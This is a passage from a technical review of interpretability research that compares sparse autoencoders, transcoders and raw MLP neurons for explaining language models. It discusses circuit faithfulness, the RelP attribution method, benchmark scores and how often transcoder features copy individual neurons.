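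An SAE on the residual stream is better for finding out what information is present at some point in the model. Suppose the stream records that a text is in French, and a certain MLP layer neither uses nor changes this. A perfect transcoder for that layer could omit the feature, but an SAE that left it out would have a larger reconstruction error. This is why Paulo and colleagues could not run standard concept-removal tests on their transcoders, as those tests assume that the features contain all the information at a token. Adding the identity matrix to W_skip makes a skip transcoder predict the whole stream after the layer, but its features still describe only the layer's own contribution.

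Neither tool explains why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". Their graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but not to the matching "Aunt" that presumably led the model to attend there.

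## Whether the neurons themselves are a good enough dictionary

An MLP layer's own neurons can serve as a dictionary that needs no training and leaves no reconstruction error. Researchers have mostly avoided using them as one because too many seemed active at once and because single neurons respond to unrelated things. Recent work suggests that both problems are smaller than people thought, at least for strong activations in later layers.

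### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues measured how many units Llama 3.1 8B needs to choose the right form of a verb. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the score m is the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has". Each sentence has a partner whose subject has the opposite grammatical number. For each of the benchmark's four sentence types, they chose the units using 300 pairs and tested them on another 40.

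They ranked all units by their estimated influence on m and kept the top k, which form the circuit. They fixed every other unit at its average activation. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

Faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Completeness = (m with only the circuit removed − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the score with every unit fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0, so low completeness is good. Suppose m₀ is 0, the full model scores 3, a circuit scores 2.7 alone, and the model scores 0.3 without that circuit. The circuit then has faithfulness 0.9 and completeness 0.1.

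Arora and colleagues first ranked units at every site by integrated gradients. This method moves a unit's activation in ten steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original, averages the gradient of m over the steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates. Only the site differed, so the ranking method cannot explain the gap.

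Arora and colleagues explain why circuits need fewer neurons than MLP output coordinates by pointing to the neurons' privileged basis. The geometry of the down-projection also helps to explain it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B writes to all 4,096 coordinates of the MLP output, so preserving its effect can take a great many output coordinates but only one neuron. Earlier studies that used output coordinates as their "neuron" baseline therefore overstated the advantage of SAEs. With integrated gradients, however, SAE features did give somewhat smaller circuits than neuron activations.

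### RelP, a better way to rank neurons

The remaining gap closed when they switched to RelP (relevance patching), a ranking method that another group developed at about the same time. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear steps with simpler ones that give the same values on the current input:

- It holds the divisor in RMSNorm fixed.
- It holds the attention weights fixed.
- It writes SiLU(g) as g times a sigmoid and holds the sigmoid fixed.

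A unit's score is the gradient of m in this simplified model, multiplied by the change in the unit's activation between the two sentences. Gated neurons need one more rule because they still multiply two inputs. Take a SwiGLU neuron with g = u = 4. Its sigmoid is 0.982, so its activation is 0.982 × 4 × 4 = 15.7. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives 15.7 for both g and u, so their sum is twice the activation. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so each input scores 7.9 and the two scores add up to the activation. The calculation takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

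With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons, or fewer than one in 2,000, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The SAE circuits needed about as many units. The comparison is fair in that Arora and colleagues also used RelP for the SAEs and tested every circuit in the original model. But RelP helped only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream. Whether neurons match SAEs therefore depends on the ranking method, but the advantage of neuron activations over output coordinates does not.

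The paper repeats the comparison on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and nearly as small as the SAE circuits, whether the SAE had 16,000 or 65,000 features. The ordering was the same in the 9B model with a 16,000-feature SAE. The paper calls the neurons "competitive" with SAEs in these models, which is a weaker result than the tie in Llama.

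The 200 neurons perform the task with help from the attention layers, which keep working normally while the researchers hold the other neurons fixed. A circuit also includes the connections between neurons. When Arora and colleagues added these, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness, which is far too many to read.

Verb agreement mostly requires the model to track one distinction, singular or plural. A harder test used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Weakening the "Texas" group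 made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling just one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The researchers sorted the neurons by hand and left out more than 200, so this is better evidence that some neurons have clear roles than that the whole circuit is readable.

### Neurons on benchmarks designed for SAEs

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) treated each neuron as a dictionary feature and evaluated the neurons with SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. They also tried keeping only the ten largest activations on each token. The table gives some of their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

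| | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Untrained layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a written explanation predicts when a unit is active | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of probes on a few units | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Success at removing a spurious correlation | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
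| Share of the layer's output explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | – |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAEs have a similar range of interpretability. The last column shows that a layer with random weights also gets respectable scores, which makes this conclusion harder to accept. On written explanations, the neurons score 0.03 above the untrained layer and the SAE scores 0.10 above it. The neurons' excellent score on concept splitting also means little if random weights do almost as well. Restricting the neurons to their ten largest activations does bring their explanation score close to the SAE's, but it also reduces probe accuracy to below that of the untrained layer.

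One author also judged 50 units of each kind by reading the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing which kind of unit it was. The author found a pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the top-10 neurons, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Much of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to surface patterns such as a particular word. For features that respond to broader concepts, the counts were 8, 9, 9 and 11, in the same order. With a single annotator and 50 units per group, these last differences are well within what chance could produce.

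Ye and colleagues count a unit as active only when its activation is positive. This works for SAEs, but a gated neuron can write just as strongly with a negative activation, so their tests probably leave out many of the neurons' strong responses.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons are a reasonable dictionary, a transcoder might rediscover them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that match individual neurons in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a high cosine similarity with the same neuron. For this comparison, they split each neuron by sign and use its effective input directions. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features form a cluster well separated from the other features.

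The paper gives two sets of figures for how common neuron features are. One covers a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model and uses a similarity threshold of 0.6. The other averages over the second half of the layers and uses a threshold of 0.7. The table shows both for the smaller-L0 Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, which each have 262,144 features, with about 45 active per token.

| Gemma 3 model | Share of dictionary, one layer, 0.6 | Share of activations, one layer, 0.6 | Share of dictionary, second half, 0.7 | Share of activations, second half, 0.7 |
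|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Neuron features are a small part of the dictionary but account for a large share of activations because they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Whether they supply over half of all activations in late layers depends on the measure, and by the stricter one they do in 7 of the 13 transcoders. In the first half of the layers, their share ranges from 10 to 46 percent. In Gemma 3 4B, it starts near zero and passes 50 percent around the middle of the model.

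Shabalin and Piotrowski say the dictionary share grows with model size because bigger models have more neurons for the same number of transcoder features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 27B model has only about three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model, but its dictionary share is five or six times as large. At the looser threshold, the 27B model also has 97,000 neuron features for the layer's 43,008 signed units, so many of the features must be near-duplicates.

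The stricter threshold seems to be better. In a sample of feature and neuron pairs with well-matched decoders, if the encoder similarity was above 0.7, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was active. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the prediction was only a little better than chance, though there were only 15 such pairs. Even a good match is inexact, since a typical neuron feature is active on about a third as many tokens as its neuron.

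These results look very different from those of an earlier comparison by Ye and colleagues, who found that only 3.2 percent of a transcoder's features matched a neuron and that 66 percent had no similar neuron. The two studies measured different things. Ye and colleagues examined one middle layer, required a similarity of 0.9 between output directions, and counted all features equally, however often they were active. They also searched only for output vectors that point the same way, so they would have missed any feature that copies the negative side of a neuron.

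### What the other features add

A transcoder's other features might still describe real computation, such as several neurons acting together. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the transcoder described earlier, whose Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's, and separated its neuron features from the rest. The neuron features alone also reach about 0.3, while the remaining features alone reach only about 0.05.

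This follows partly from the definition, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per neuron, and a copy of a neuron automatically matches one of them. But a feature that merges several neurons can score just as well. If four neurons respond equally strongly and have orthogonal input and output directions, a copy of one has a similarity of 0.5 with their combined Jacobian, and so does a single feature that sums all four. The low score of the other features is therefore informative, at least about small changes to the input. The study did not test larger interventions in the same way.

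They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed and checked which features appeared in both. The next table shows the results for transcoders that keep the 64 most active features on each token.

| Transcoder features | Recur with another seed | Neuron features | Both | Share of recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
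| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

About nine in ten neuron features recur in dictionaries of every width. As the dictionaries grow to a million features, the number of recurring features levels off at about 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 signed units. This supports the view that much of a wide transcoder is arbitrary.

The result does not carry over to transcoders with the JumpReLU activation function, such as those in Gemma Scope. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so neuron features made up at most a fifth of the recurring ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this in an appendix and do not explain what the other recurring features are. The claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is therefore too strong.

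A study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B gives more mixed evidence than the paper suggests. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, 87 features write to the same small subspace, and 63 of them closely match neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Removing the 63 reduced it only to 75.2 percent, while removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The paper treats the 24 as artefacts of training, but they seem to matter when the 63 are also removed.

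### Replacing a layer with its strongest neurons

Another test is to run the model with only a few dozen neurons active per layer and see how much its predictions change. Ameisen and colleagues reported that thresholded neurons change the predictions more than transcoders do and reconstruct the layer's output less accurately. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed both results for Gemma 3 4B. Keeping only the largest activations gave a larger squared error than predicting the average output. One likely reason is that Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which can magnify what remains after pruning.

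They then trained a linear map, with a bias, to correct the output of the pruned layer. The corrected neurons changed the model's predicted probabilities less than the transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but their reconstruction error was still considerably larger. Adding a trained path from the layer's input to its output reduced this error further but did not improve the predictions. The pattern was similar in other models.

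Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the neurons. The correction was trained partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reconstruct the MLP's output. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same extra training. The correction is also a dense matrix that we would have to interpret along with the neurons.

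### Word pairs

Neurons do much worse on very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for units, either neurons or transcoder features, that respond to both words together but not to either alone. They searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, chose the best single unit of each kind for each pair, and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. It did for 75.6 percent of pairs with transcoder features and 0.0 percent with neurons.

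The neurons carry the information. A probe on eight neurons distinguished the pairs from similar text with a score of about 0.98 to 0.99 out of 1. The same was true of the three "social security" neurons described earlier. But a billion tokens of web text contained about 31 million different pairs, so the layer has too few neurons to give each pair its own.

The transcoder's success depends heavily on how it is trained. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary transcoder matched only 2.6 percent of pairs. Training nested parts of the dictionary to work on their own raised this to 21.7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for neurons. It is also unclear whether the model uses units for word pairs, since a transcoder might learn them because the pairs are common in its training text.

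In later layers, learned features can also separate the meanings of a single neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding text such as "teddy". A transcoder trained on that layer has features that respond only to "red". Their output directions are roughly combinations of a few neurons. One of these features has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the closest single neuron and 0.85 with a combination of four.

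### Why earlier studies favoured learned features

Earlier studies generally found learned features more interpretable than neurons. For example, the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found was much more specific than the best-matching neuron. The newer results differ mostly because those studies examined different activations and concepts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked which unit an extra text belonged to. When all the texts came from the units' strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the full range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than those of transcoder features. The toy models of superposition showed the same contrast between strong and weak activations. It also fits the rise in explanation scores when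 Ye and colleagues kept only the top ten neurons.

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the strongest transcoder feature on a token typically corresponds to the neuron with the 12th-largest activation, but the 32nd-strongest feature corresponds to roughly the 250th. If we keep only the 64 neurons with the largest activations, we lose many that correspond to transcoder features.

Whether neurons are good enough also depends on the number of concepts. On 113 general classification tasks, covering topics such as sentiment, language and toxicity, the best single neuron did at least as well on average as the best transcoder feature in all eight models tested. A layer with thousands of neurons can easily contain a good one for each broad category, and subject-verb agreement needs even fewer neurons. Thousands of word pairs are a much harder test. Probes can also make either dictionary look better than it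 is, because a unit may predict a concept well without representing it, as the neurons did for the word pairs.

Neurons are a strong starting point, and may be enough, for tracing a behaviour that depends on a few broad concepts in later layers. They are a poor choice for listing the specific concepts that a layer distinguishes, especially an early one.

### Layers with many more neurons

This balance may shift in mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small MLPs and send each token to only a few of them. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 signed units, about as many as a typical transcoder has features. A transcoder trained on such a layer recovered only 26 percent of the neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders in these models. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, single neurons matched 20.1 percent of the word pairs, compared with none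 in the dense Gemma 3 4B.

This evidence is preliminary. All 13 transcoders in the main comparison are for dense models, most of the text was in English, and automated judges gave the interpretability scores. Arora and colleagues also tested only dense models, and they say their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.
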